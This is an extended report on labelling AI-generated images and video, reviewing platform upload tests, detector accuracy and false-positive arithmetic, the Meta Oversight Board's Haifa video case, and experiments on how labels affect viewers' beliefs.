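The samples are small, and extra files from the same tool add little information. If LinkedIn can't read the mark on Meta AI's images, for example, it will miss all of them, however many are posted. Adding a new tool can change the result a lot. The September test used far fewer files than Indicator's audits, but it is more informative in this respect because it covered ten tools. Its YouTube result still rests on eight videos, so one more label would have raised the score from 63% to 75%.

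The 33% from October 2025 and the 61% from September 2026 don't measure progress precisely, because the tests used different tools and the later one included X but not LinkedIn or Pinterest. The comparison is most convincing where the tests covered the same thing and the result changed, as with platforms recognising their own companies' content.

Rijsbosch and colleagues acknowledge that posting everything from one account in a short period could have affected their results. A platform might also run its more intensive checks only on posts that are attracting viewers, though nobody outside the platforms knows whether any do. If one does, tests using posts with no audience would underestimate how often it labels popular videos.

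Other features of the tests make coverage look better than it is. The testers used tools that mostly mark their output, and they had no reason to remove the marks, whereas people who want to deceive can choose a different tool or take a screenshot. The testers also posted only AI content, so none of the four tests measured false positives, and a platform that put an AI label on every post would have got a perfect score.

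The dates also limit what the tests can show about the current rules. Indicator's *AI labels* archive dates its audits to 23 October 2025 and 18 March 2026, before YouTube's change in May and before any of the EU's marking duties applied. The September test came after both, but during the EU's grace period for existing generators.

In September, the platforms missed 23 uploads. The marking duty could have prevented at most five of these failures, because in the other 18 the tool had already put a machine-readable mark in the file.

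## What happens when nobody discloses and the file has no mark?

If the creator doesn't disclose and the file has no mark, a platform can use a detector or a human reviewer to judge whether AI made the content, or it can leave the post alone. In tests published in 2026, publicly available detectors did little better than chance on videos from new generators, and people missed many of the fakes too. If most uploads are genuine, even a far better detector would wrongly label many of them as AI.

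### Files that never had a mark

Screenshots and some apps remove the marks from many files, but other files never had one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, an AI model whose developer has published the trained network, and run it at home. Users also control the software that runs the model, so they can delete the step that adds a watermark or a Content Credential.

With an open-source video generator, no company checks what the user asks for. Liang, Ma and colleagues tested nine generators in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). They gave each one the first frame of real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and had it invent what happened next. The four open-source generators produced videos for all 1,830 clips, while the safety filters on the five commercial services blocked some of the requests.

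The open-source videos were less convincing, though. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of them as AI-made, compared with 52.9% of the commercial ones. They mistook more than half of the videos from two commercial generators, Seedance 2.0 and Kling, for real footage. The most convincing fakes in this test therefore came from companies that can mark their output, which is an argument for marking laws. That argument may not hold if open-weight models keep improving.

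### How a detector works

A detector scores each picture or video for how likely it is to be AI-made, and the platform acts on scores above a threshold.

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, describe the main ways of producing the score for images. Some detectors search for traces of how a generator builds a picture. Generators often enlarge a small grid of numbers in steps, and this leaves unnatural patterns in the fine detail. Other detectors start from a general-purpose image model such as CLIP, which summarises each picture as a list of numbers, and add a simple classifier that has learned to separate real pictures from AI ones. A few rebuild the picture with a generator and measure the difference, on the theory that a generator can reproduce an AI image more closely than a photograph.

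Video detectors can also compare frames, looking for movement that a camera wouldn't have recorded. A newer option is to ask a multimodal model, a chatbot-style model that accepts pictures and video, whether the clip is real.

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and one that guesses has 50%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an item as fake. That makes it useful for comparing detectors, but also means it doesn't show how many people a platform would wrongly accuse.

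### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

#### New generators

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors that had AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6% in earlier published tests. On the crisis videos, the seven detectors' average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairs, the AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to rate the fakes as more real than the real clips.

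A platform couldn't have solved this by picking the detector with the best published score, because the rankings changed between tests. UnivFD ranked second of six on an earlier benchmark but sixth on the crisis videos, while NPR rose from sixth to third.

Part of the drop probably reflects a stricter test. Liang and colleagues saved real and fake clips in the same video format, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising the format. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that differences in compression and resolution distorted the results of GenImage, an older benchmark with millions of images. But Liang and colleagues also removed the sound from every clip, which took away a clue that a platform would normally have.

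The multimodal models did somewhat better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right about 63% of the time when real and fake clips were weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score ranged from 54% on Seedance 2.0 to 75% on the open-source generator LTX. An accuracy of 63% is far too low for automatic labels, though newer models may well improve on it.

*DF26* (2026) found a similar pattern in videos of people speaking, such as studio interviews. Most detectors did well on an older test set and worse on videos from seven recent generators.

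Commercial detectors have the same trouble with content in circulation. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), the accuracy figures were markedly lower than the vendors' marketing claims.

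#### Compression

Compression makes video files smaller by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, but many of the traces that detectors rely on are in that detail.

Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as people share it on social media. They then gave the resulting clips to multimodal models that other researchers had trained to detect AI video. These models caught 46.0% of the fakes on average before the simulated sharing and 1.4% afterwards.

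The first platform to receive a synthetic video has the best chance of detecting it, because it can run its detector before compressing the file. A platform that receives a repost has to work with a file that earlier platforms have already compressed. Reposting can also damage or remove marks, so detectors and marks tend to fail on the same files.

#### Partial edits

Detectors also perform poorly when most of the content is real. In a 2026 newspaper test published in the Oman Observer, most detectors missed AI edits to genuine pictures. Most also classified a picture from the White House as real, although it was an altered photograph of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

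The crisis videos also provide some indirect evidence. The specially trained multimodal models caught 70.5% of fakes when the generator worked from a text prompt alone, 42.7% when it started from a real first frame, and 28.3% when it had both a real first frame and a real last frame. The seven conventional detectors did badly in all three conditions, without the same steady decline.

This weakness is serious because someone who wants to deceive has good reason to start from a real picture. An AI-generated tornado added to a real photograph of the town is more convincing than one in an invented town, and probably harder to detect.

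### The AI companies' own detectors

In August 2026, laws in California and the EU began requiring AI companies to offer public checking tools. That month, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, looked for these tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* presents their findings on thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney, TikTok and the voice generator ElevenLabs.

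Indicator found detectors for only six of the thirteen companies, and only one of those detectors correctly identified every image that its own company's AI had made. Some of the other seven companies may still have been in the EU's grace period, but California's law already applied to services of their size.

The companies' task was much easier than a platform's because each tool had to recognise only one company's output, and the company could put a mark in the file. A tool that relies on such marks is of little use for a file that has lost its mark or came from an open-weight model.

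### A million uploads

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 videos to a platform and 5% of them are AI-made. The platform's detector catches 90% of the AI videos and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well detectors work.

| | AI-made | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Uploads** | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| **Labelled** | 45,000 | 19,000 |
| **Not labelled** | 5,000 | 931,000 |

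The platform applies 64,000 labels, and 19,000 of them, about 30%, are wrong. The share is this high because the 2% error rate applies to videos made without AI, and there are 19 times as many of those as AI videos.

In general, if *b* is the share of uploads that are AI-made, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of genuine uploads that it wrongly flags:

share of labels that are wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb)

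The share of labels that are wrong depends heavily on *b*, the fraction of uploads that are AI-made. If only 1% are, the same detector produces 9,000 correct labels and 19,800 wrong ones, so 69% are wrong. If half are, only about 2% of the labels are wrong. A platform can therefore get more reliable labels by running its detector mainly where AI content is common, for example on accounts that have posted a lot of it before, but it will then miss fakes from accounts with no such history.

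No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024, and even that accuracy would be too low to label videos reliably when few are AI-generated. If 50,000 of 1 million videos were AI-generated, a detector that was right about 90% of the AI videos and 90% of the genuine ones would correctly label 45,000 videos and wrongly label 95,000, so 68% of its labels would be false.

#### Moving the threshold

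The platform can reduce false accusations by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more fakes. Here are three settings for an invented detector, with the same million uploads:

| Threshold | AI videos caught | AI videos missed | Genuine videos labelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 48,500 (97%) | 1,500 | 76,000 (8%) | 61% |
| **Medium** | 45,000 (90%) | 5,000 | 19,000 (2%) | 30% |
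| **High** | 30,000 (60%) | 20,000 | 1,900 (0.2%) | 6% |

The right threshold depends on how the platform uses the detector. Publicly labeling someone's storm footage as AI-made requires a high threshold. A low one may be acceptable if the detector only sends videos to human reviewers, because a false alarm then takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. However, reviewers would have to look at 124,500 videos at the low threshold, so this works only if the platform employs enough of them.

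Real detectors perform much worse. Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve of them on a 2026 set of real and AI images, fixing the share of real images that each could wrongly flag. With that share at 1%, none caught more than 3.8% of the AI images. For the million uploads above, a detector catching 3.8% would correctly label 1,900 AI images and wrongly label 9,500 real ones. With the share at 5%, the best detector caught 13.5% of the AI images.

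The seven conventional video detectors did even worse. When they wrongly flagged 5% of the real crisis clips, they caught an average of 4.4% of the fakes from commercial generators, slightly less than a platform would catch by labelling 5% of all videos at random. The highest catch rate for any one detector on any one generator's fakes was 25%.

#### A safe threshold can stop being safe

A platform has to choose a detector's threshold using test data, and the data go out of date. von Stryk and Keuper showed how much this matters with 9,115 ordinary smartphone photographs. They set each detector's threshold where its error rates on real and fake images were equal, first with AI images from an older type of generator and then with modern ones.

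With the older images, several detectors seemed usable because they wrongly flagged at most 11% of the phone photographs, and UnivFD flagged only 0.2%. With the modern images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the same photographs, and UnivFD flagged 39.1%. The rates rose because the detectors gave many modern fakes such low scores that the threshold had to be much lower to catch a fair share of them, and many real photographs then scored above it.

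No platform would knowingly accept a false positive rate of 39%, so these figures aren't a forecast of what YouTube or Instagram would do. A company that kept the old threshold would wrongly accuse few people but miss most modern fakes, and it might not notice the misses if it tested the detector only on old images.

von Stryk and Keuper suspected that recent phones would cause extra false positives, because their cameras use neural networks to merge exposures and remove noise. Their collection can't settle this. Of the roughly 676,000 photographs in it that they could match to a phone's release date, only 212 came from models released in 2021 or later.

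### Automatic labels on YouTube

YouTube has been adding labels based on its own detection since May 2026. It may do better than the detectors in these tests, because it can retrain its software on new uploads and may be able to use an account's history as well as the video. But neither YouTube's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate or a threshold, and outsiders can see only the resulting labels.

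In a September 2026 upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube labelled Luma's video, which had no machine-readable mark, so its detection system probably recognised the video. But YouTube did not label hyperrealistic videos from Grok, OpenAI and Kling, which are the sort of content the system should detect. The test was too small to estimate a detection rate.

YouTube's automatic labels may also miss fakes whose creators answer "No" to the AI question from the start. In May, YouTube promised the labels only where the creator leaves that question unanswered. Its help page doesn't repeat the condition, so YouTube may also check videos whose creators answered "No".

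In October 2026, YouTube extended its labelling to AI-generated music in its main app and on its music service, according to Hutchinson's *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (2026).

#### Correcting a wrong label

Creators can remove most automatic labels by answering "No", which is quicker than a normal appeal because it doesn't need YouTube's approval. But on its help page, YouTube promises notifications only for labels on or below the player, so a creator might not notice one in the expanded description. The page also lists no further step for creators who can't remove a wrong label, such as one YouTube applied after a manual review.

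The easy correction limits the harm from false positives but makes the answers less informative. In the example with a million uploads, suppose all 19,000 people with wrong labels answer "No", and so do a third of the 45,000 people with correct ones. YouTube would receive 34,000 "No" answers, and 15,000 of them (44%) would be false. It would have to review the videos to tell which ones.

#### Reported false positives

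The best-known complaint so far concerns recommendations, not labels. In August 2026, Kurzgesagt, an educational animation channel with more than 25 million subscribers, said that YouTube's automatic AI detection had mistaken its work for AI slop (Tagliaferri, 2026, *Kurzgesagt accusato erroneamente di creare spazzatura IA da YouTube*).

Kurzgesagt had noticed odd changes in its view counts. A film about "superpredators" was then its worst performer since 2013, although more people than usual clicked on it and they watched for longer. The channel says it contacted YouTube, which quickly found the cause. The team took the film down, planned to publish an updated version, and said it could only hope YouTube had really fixed the fault.

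Someone who receives a wrong label can see it, but Kurzgesagt had to infer the problem from its statistics. The channel was large enough to get YouTube's attention, but vidIQ, a company that analyses how YouTube channels perform, worried that other creators might not notice such an error or be able to get help.

Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that by June, YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. Smaller creators who make their own videos but never show their faces were already complaining that the crackdown was hurting them too.

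These cases don't show how often YouTube puts an AI label on a genuine video. YouTube may use different software to detect slop and to apply labels, and people whose videos it judged correctly have no reason to complain. But the Kurzgesagt case suggests that false positives won't be spread evenly, because a detector that mistakes a particular style for AI will keep flagging the same creators.

### The Haifa video

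Meta's Oversight Board has documented one case of a missing label in unusual detail. It began on 15 June 2025, two days after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites and Iran began firing missiles at Israeli cities.

A Facebook page with 161,000 followers that presented itself as a news source posted a fabricated video of wrecked buildings, rubble and smoke. The text over the video read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", with the day's date. Missiles were falling on Haifa, a city in northern Israel, at about that time. The person who posted the video was in the Philippines.

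The video seems to have started on TikTok. The news agency AFP had determined that a very similar TikTok clip was false and AI-generated, and AFP's stills matched frames of the Facebook version. Similar posts also appeared on Instagram and X. On Facebook, the video received more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

The BBC reported that three AI videos about the conflict between Israel and Iran had drawn over 100 million views. Israel's foreign minister shared a clip that appeared to show an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The prison had been attacked, but forensic analysts later judged that the clip was probably AI-generated.

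#### Why no label appeared

Meta missed several chances to label the Haifa video.

The person who posted the video didn't disclose that AI had made it, which is unsurprising because the page was posing as a news outlet. Meta couldn't have labelled the video automatically even if the file had been marked, because at the time it could apply its automatic "AI info" label only to still images with a readable signal in their metadata.

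Six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's automated systems didn't prioritize it for human review. Several commenters said the video was AI-generated. On the day it was posted, a Meta misinformation classifier put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because Meta sends them more posts than they can handle. If they had rated it "false," Meta would have labeled the video and reduced its reach. Meta can apply a rating to identical and nearly identical posts, but it didn't apply AFP's rating of the similar clip to this one, possibly because this version had text on top.

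That left Meta's stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". Only its in-house policy teams can apply these, and only after someone escalates a post to them, which nobody did. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both countries, but this didn't change its automated moderation.

A better AI detector might not have changed the outcome. Meta's software flagged the video as possible misinformation, users reported it, and a news agency had already debunked a near-copy, but nobody who could add a label looked at it. A detector with a low threshold would have sent more posts to reviewers who already couldn't keep up.

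#### What Meta did once the Board took the case

One of the users who had reported the video appealed to Meta and then to the Board. The user objected to Meta allowing "terrorism acts" on the platform, but didn't clearly indicate that they knew the video was fake. User reports are therefore an uncertain way to identify AI-made content, even when the reported post is AI-made.

After the Board selected the case, Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. It said that no outside expert had flagged the video and that the post didn't directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm, which is Meta's test for removing misinformation. Its policy teams examined the video for the first time and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent.

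The Board also asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting the person's identity, one because its owner had another account that was disabled, and one for artificially boosting engagement. Disabling the accounts removed the page and the video. Until then, the page was eligible to earn money through Stars, Meta's scheme for payments from viewers.

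#### The decision of 10 March 2026

The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, since it was unlikely to cause violence. But it overturned Meta's decision not to give the post a "High Risk AI" label, because the video could have misled the public about an important matter at a critical time. It also criticised Meta for relying on outside partners to flag the risk without assessing it itself.

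The ruling came almost nine months after the post, when the page was already gone, so Meta could no longer label the original. The Board had found other versions of the video, all unlabelled, on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post.

The label might not have achieved much. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts with a "High Risk AI" label or stop recommending them, though people who try to reshare one may see a warning first. Some Board members thought this was too weak for wartime and wanted Meta to also limit the distribution of labeled posts.

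The Board made seven recommendations. Meta had to respond publicly within 60 days, and did so on 8 May. According to Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, its answers were:

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write a separate Community Standard for AI content, covering origin records, labels and disclosure | Declined |
| Look for dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for outside partners | Already part of its work |
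| Show users Content Credentials whenever they are available | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Add Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything Meta AI makes | Partly implemented |
| Apply the "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for not disclosing | Assessing feasibility |

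Mansour co-chairs the Board, so he isn't a neutral judge of Meta's response, but his impatience seems reasonable because some earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. The item on penalties ought to be easy, because Meta had already given the Board an outline of them. Meta penalises people only after repeated failures to disclose and an escalation, by limiting the distribution of their content or temporarily suspending some features. Publishing that outline and the criteria wouldn't require new technology.

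For crises, Meta pointed to a list of harmful claims that it reviews with experts before important events so that it can act on them quickly. Mansour objected that this helps only with crises Meta can predict. An advance list might have included false reports of destroyed Israeli cities, but probably not a particular clip that had just arrived from TikTok.

The Board asked Meta to publish data on how well its detection tools perform, broken down by language and country, with separate figures for crises. This data would be more useful than another promise to invest in detection, particularly if it included false positives. The Board also asked for quarterly counts of the "High Risk" labels Meta applied in 2026. Those counts would show whether Meta was using the labels more, but not how many posts should have had one.

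Meta has made progress on the ordinary label. Instagram labelled most of the videos in the September 2026 upload test, but most of those files had readable marks. Labelling an unmarked video still depends on a detector or on someone at Meta reviewing it.

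## Do labels change what viewers believe?

People believe a misleading image's claim slightly less when the image has an AI label. But in the most direct test on written arguments, an AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive, and deepfake confessions have influenced many viewers who knew the videos were fake. These results are compatible because knowing that something was made by AI is a good reason to doubt that a picture records a real event but a weak reason to reject an argument.

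### Misleading images

The best evidence on images comes from two experiments that Wittenberg and colleagues ran in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. In the first, in October, they tested 14 posts and found that labels reduced belief in a post's main claim by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. In December, they tested 29 posts on 4,356 new people and found a similar reduction of 0.25 standard deviations.

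The October labels imitated wording that platforms already used, so they differed from each other in several ways at once. For December, the researchers built the labels from parts. A label could state that AI had generated the image, that someone had edited or digitally altered it, or neither. It could also carry a warning that the image "could mislead people". The researchers could then measure the effects of process labels and harm labels separately and together.

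The table shows how much each label changed belief, in standard deviations:

| Label | October 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated** | −0.14 | about −0.23 |
| **Altered** | – | about −0.17 |
| **Manipulated** | −0.27 | – |
| **False** | −0.23 | – |
| **Misleading** | – | about −0.21 |
| **AI-generated and misleading** | – | −0.34 |
| **Altered and misleading** | – | −0.28 |

The figures marked "about" are calculations from the published estimates of each part's average effect and of how the parts combine.

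In October, the label "Manipulated" reduced belief by almost twice as much as "AI-Generated". The gap was 0.13, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.24, so it could be quite small. In December, a plain AI label worked about as well as a plain warning. The case for harm labels over process labels is therefore weaker than it looks from the October results alone. There is better evidence that using both works best, although the combined label's effect (0.34) was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects (0.44).

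Even a "False" label citing a review by independent fact-checkers reduced belief by only 0.23 standard deviations. Small effects are therefore not unique to AI labels, and a platform that replaced those labels with fact-checks might not reduce each viewer's belief much further.

In December, participants also rated how credible the image was. Labels reduced this rating by 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the claim itself. Some people apparently decided that the picture was fake but that the event might still have happened. This isn't unreasonable, since someone who learns that a tornado picture is synthetic might suppose that the poster used it to illustrate a real storm warning.

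A combined label is hard to use because someone must first judge that the content is misleading, and nobody at Meta did so in time for the Haifa video. A plain "AI-generated" label needs only a readable mark, so it will probably remain the most common label even if it is less effective.

#### Disbelieving a post and sharing it anyway

The plain AI label barely changed how likely people said they were to share a post. Their stated intentions fell by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero. In October, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced intentions to share.

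The AI label may still have had a modest effect, since the confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.15 and 0.18. Carney and colleagues found a drop in likes on TikTok, but their field study covered ordinary posts, whereas Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading fakes, so the two results may not conflict.

People share things for reasons other than thinking them true. A funny fake picture of a celebrity may be just as funny with a label. Unchanged sharing is good for artists who label their work, but a plain AI label looks inadequate for slowing the spread of a fake tornado during a storm.

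### Written arguments

Chinese and EU law cover labels on text more than the platforms' rules do, but text allows a cleaner test of persuasion, because an argument can be sound regardless of who wrote it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Their sample came from a panel that recruits people at random from a list of postal addresses, which makes it more representative than the volunteer panels most of these studies use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment people receive whether or not they work), laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

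The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it one point lower. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and general concern about misinformation online hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues gave a random half of their sample a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy less in that group. Their estimates imply a drop of about 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation and about 0.24 among those who hadn't. The researchers had expected a larger drop among people who had just been thinking about AI, and they suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. At the time, about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused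 much of the drop, the same label would probably have a smaller effect today.

The result on policy support is harder to interpret. All participants read an article, and none reported their support beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and measured their support for the policy before and after. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing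 about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, which is effectively no difference. The confidence interval ran from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect.

Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so inattention can't explain this result. But 31% of those who saw no label also thought so, which weakened the contrast between the two groups. Among people who believed the label they saw, AI-labelled messages moved opinion 1.8 points less than the same messages credited to a human expert, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Older participants also responded somewhat less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written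 than to those labelled as human-written.

The study by Gallegos and colleagues was designed in a way that made the label unusually unlikely to weaken the messages' persuasiveness. The wording "Expert AI model" is more flattering than any label TikTok puts on videos, and the messages relied on evidence and logic. The researchers also picked policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have room to persuade. A plain "AI-generated" label on an emotional appeal could have a larger effect. The flattering wording may also explain why this label didn't reduce perceived accuracy, while the ChatGPT label in Britain did. Another possible reason is that the American participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are relatively familiar with AI text.

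### Deepfake videos

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake still influences people who know it is fake. They made their own videos, so no participant could have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official called John Carter, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

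An experiment with 275 Americans in April 2023 had the most useful comparisons:

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| **Video with the confession drowned out by a slot machine** | −0.29 | 10% |
| **Deepfake, no warning** | 2.14 | 86% |
| **Deepfake, after a warning that deepfakes exist** | 0.73 | 62% |
| **Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one** | 0.62 | 47% |

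Compared with the drowned-out version, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect, though the exact percentage is uncertain because each group had only 34 to 48 people. This is a large reduction, although Clark and Lewandowsky emphasise the effect that remained. Their warnings lowered guilt ratings by roughly one standard deviation, about four times the reduction in belief that labels produced for images. This is probably because people read the warning before the video started, instead of finding a small banner under it.

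The warning that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make people any more likely to think that this video was fake. They seem to have become warier of the video without deciding whether it was fake. Such a warning could also make people wrongly doubt real videos.

Some participants believed the specific warning but relied on the video anyway. In an earlier version of the experiment, run in November 2022, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake. Twenty-eight of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed.

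The result also held for a less serious accusation. In September 2024, 223 British participants watched a vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating a burger. When the video was a deepfake, a warning reduced the share who believed the confession because of the video from 87.5% to 56%.

#### The trouble with fictional suspects

John Carter is fictional, so nobody could be right or wrong about his guilt. Participants had to work out what was true inside a story, and the video was almost the only information they had. People who watch a crime film conclude that a character is guilty while knowing that an actor is speaking the lines. Some participants may have treated the deepfake the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but accept that they can't rule it out.

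Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the main finding in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, with far larger samples of 1,250 British people in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning went further than an ordinary AI label, adding that the content was "likely to be false". It reduced the politician's perceived guilt, but warned participants still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than participants who saw no video did.

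The researchers also tried discrediting the witness. In one version, a voiceover introduced her as a publicity seeker with old fraud convictions. With this introduction and the warning, the deepfake still had about half the effect it had when there was no warning and the voiceover called her a respected doctor. The team again included Clark and Lewandowsky and used a fictional story. The larger samples make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the results still may not apply to real suspects.

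Research on politicians gives some reason to think the effect isn't just an artefact of fiction. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) surveyed people in the United States and the Netherlands in three waves, measuring support for politicians rather than asking anyone to guess how a story ends. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected a fake, and that fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage.

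### Why can a fake persuade people who don't believe it?

An AI label doesn't establish what happened. A viewer who learns that the video of Carter is a deepfake should go back to not knowing whether he took the bribe, but people find that uncertainty uncomfortable. Spearing and colleagues draw on research into the "continued influence effect", in which misinformation keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction. On this theory, people build a mental account of an event, and a correction that removes the culprit leaves a gap in it. Unless they get another explanation, they tend to keep using the old one.

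If that is right, a correction that tells viewers what happened should work better than a label. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) offers some support. In an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals planted false memories and in some cases reduced stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after debriefing. The debriefing presumably told participants that the scandals never happened, which an AI label can't do.

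The same study found that deepfakes weren't consistently more effective than plain text. Their lingering influence may therefore depend less on the realism of video than on how people deal with any accusation when they have no better explanation to replace it.

A photograph of a flooded street is evidence only because a camera was there, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it. The case for paying college athletes doesn't depend on its author having witnessed anything, so a reader who finds it convincing can rationally stay convinced after learning that a machine wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues' finding that labels did not make AI-written arguments less persuasive is a failure of labels only if labels were meant to protect people from AI arguments, including good ones.

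Many videos mix evidence and argument. The American Prospect describes a deepfake that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released during the 2026 midterm campaign. It showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appearing to read out old social media posts. Talarico had written the posts, so a viewer who noticed the AI label would have no reason to discount the words. Only the performance was fake, but a hostile performance can make old words more damaging.

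A third possibility is that labels change how viewers feel, but the evidence is mixed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* measured a slow brain signal that tends to grow with emotional engagement. Among its 30 participants, labels affected attention to a face but not this signal. In an earlier experiment that the study reviews, however, the usual early response to a smile largely disappeared when people believed AI had made the face. Neither experiment used scenes like a burning building or a crying child, where an emotional reaction might matter most.

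### Wording, size and placement

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested label design most broadly, comparing ten designs that varied in tone, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail. The researchers showed images to 911 people. People most trusted a design that mentioned "Content Credentials", and those who trusted the platform tended to trust its label too. Overall, labels didn't significantly change whether people said they would like, comment on or share a post, in line with the results for the plain AI label in the 2023 experiments.

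Wording affects what people learn as well as what they believe. In Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment, participants rated "AI-generated" much more helpful than "altered" for understanding how an image was made. This result counts against YouTube's older phrase, "Altered or synthetic content". In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a participant who read YouTube's wording concluded that the video had been edited, but not that AI had generated it.

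More detailed disclosures aren't always better. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which long disclosures about AI use in news led people to check sources more but reduced their trust in the news and their willingness to subscribe, although people had said they wanted the detail. In the paper's own test, 15 viewers could inspect how creators had made images about a war. They valued the explanations, but a good explanation didn't reliably make them trust what the image showed. Their caution was arguably justified, because an honest account of how someone made an image is weak evidence that the image shows the war accurately.

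#### Do people notice the label?

Some people don't notice a label even on an uncluttered survey page. Wittenberg and colleagues put a small banner below the image, and some participants commented that they had missed it at first. In the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, nearly half of the people shown a labeled AI image still said that AI hadn't made it. Some may have read the label and disbelieved it, but many probably overlooked it.

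In the interviews in *Signals of Provenance*, sighted participants liked a single line of text under a post because it was easy to understand and didn't get in the way. They had trouble finding notices inside descriptions and were unlikely to read long ones. One participant was unsure whether a rotating line of text had said "AI info". Blind and low-vision participants often missed even the single line, because their screen-reading software didn't work well with the way the apps arranged it.

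Accessibility gets little attention in the debate over labels, although people who can't see a video may need a notice more than those who can look for visual flaws such as misshapen hands. A label that a screen reader announces before the video starts would be easy to understand and take up no screen space.

Labels also compete with the picture for attention. In the eye-tracking study, people looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances, but not for longer in total. A more prominent label might therefore leave less attention for the content. Presumably a platform would want this for a fake tornado, but an artist would worry about it for an animated film.

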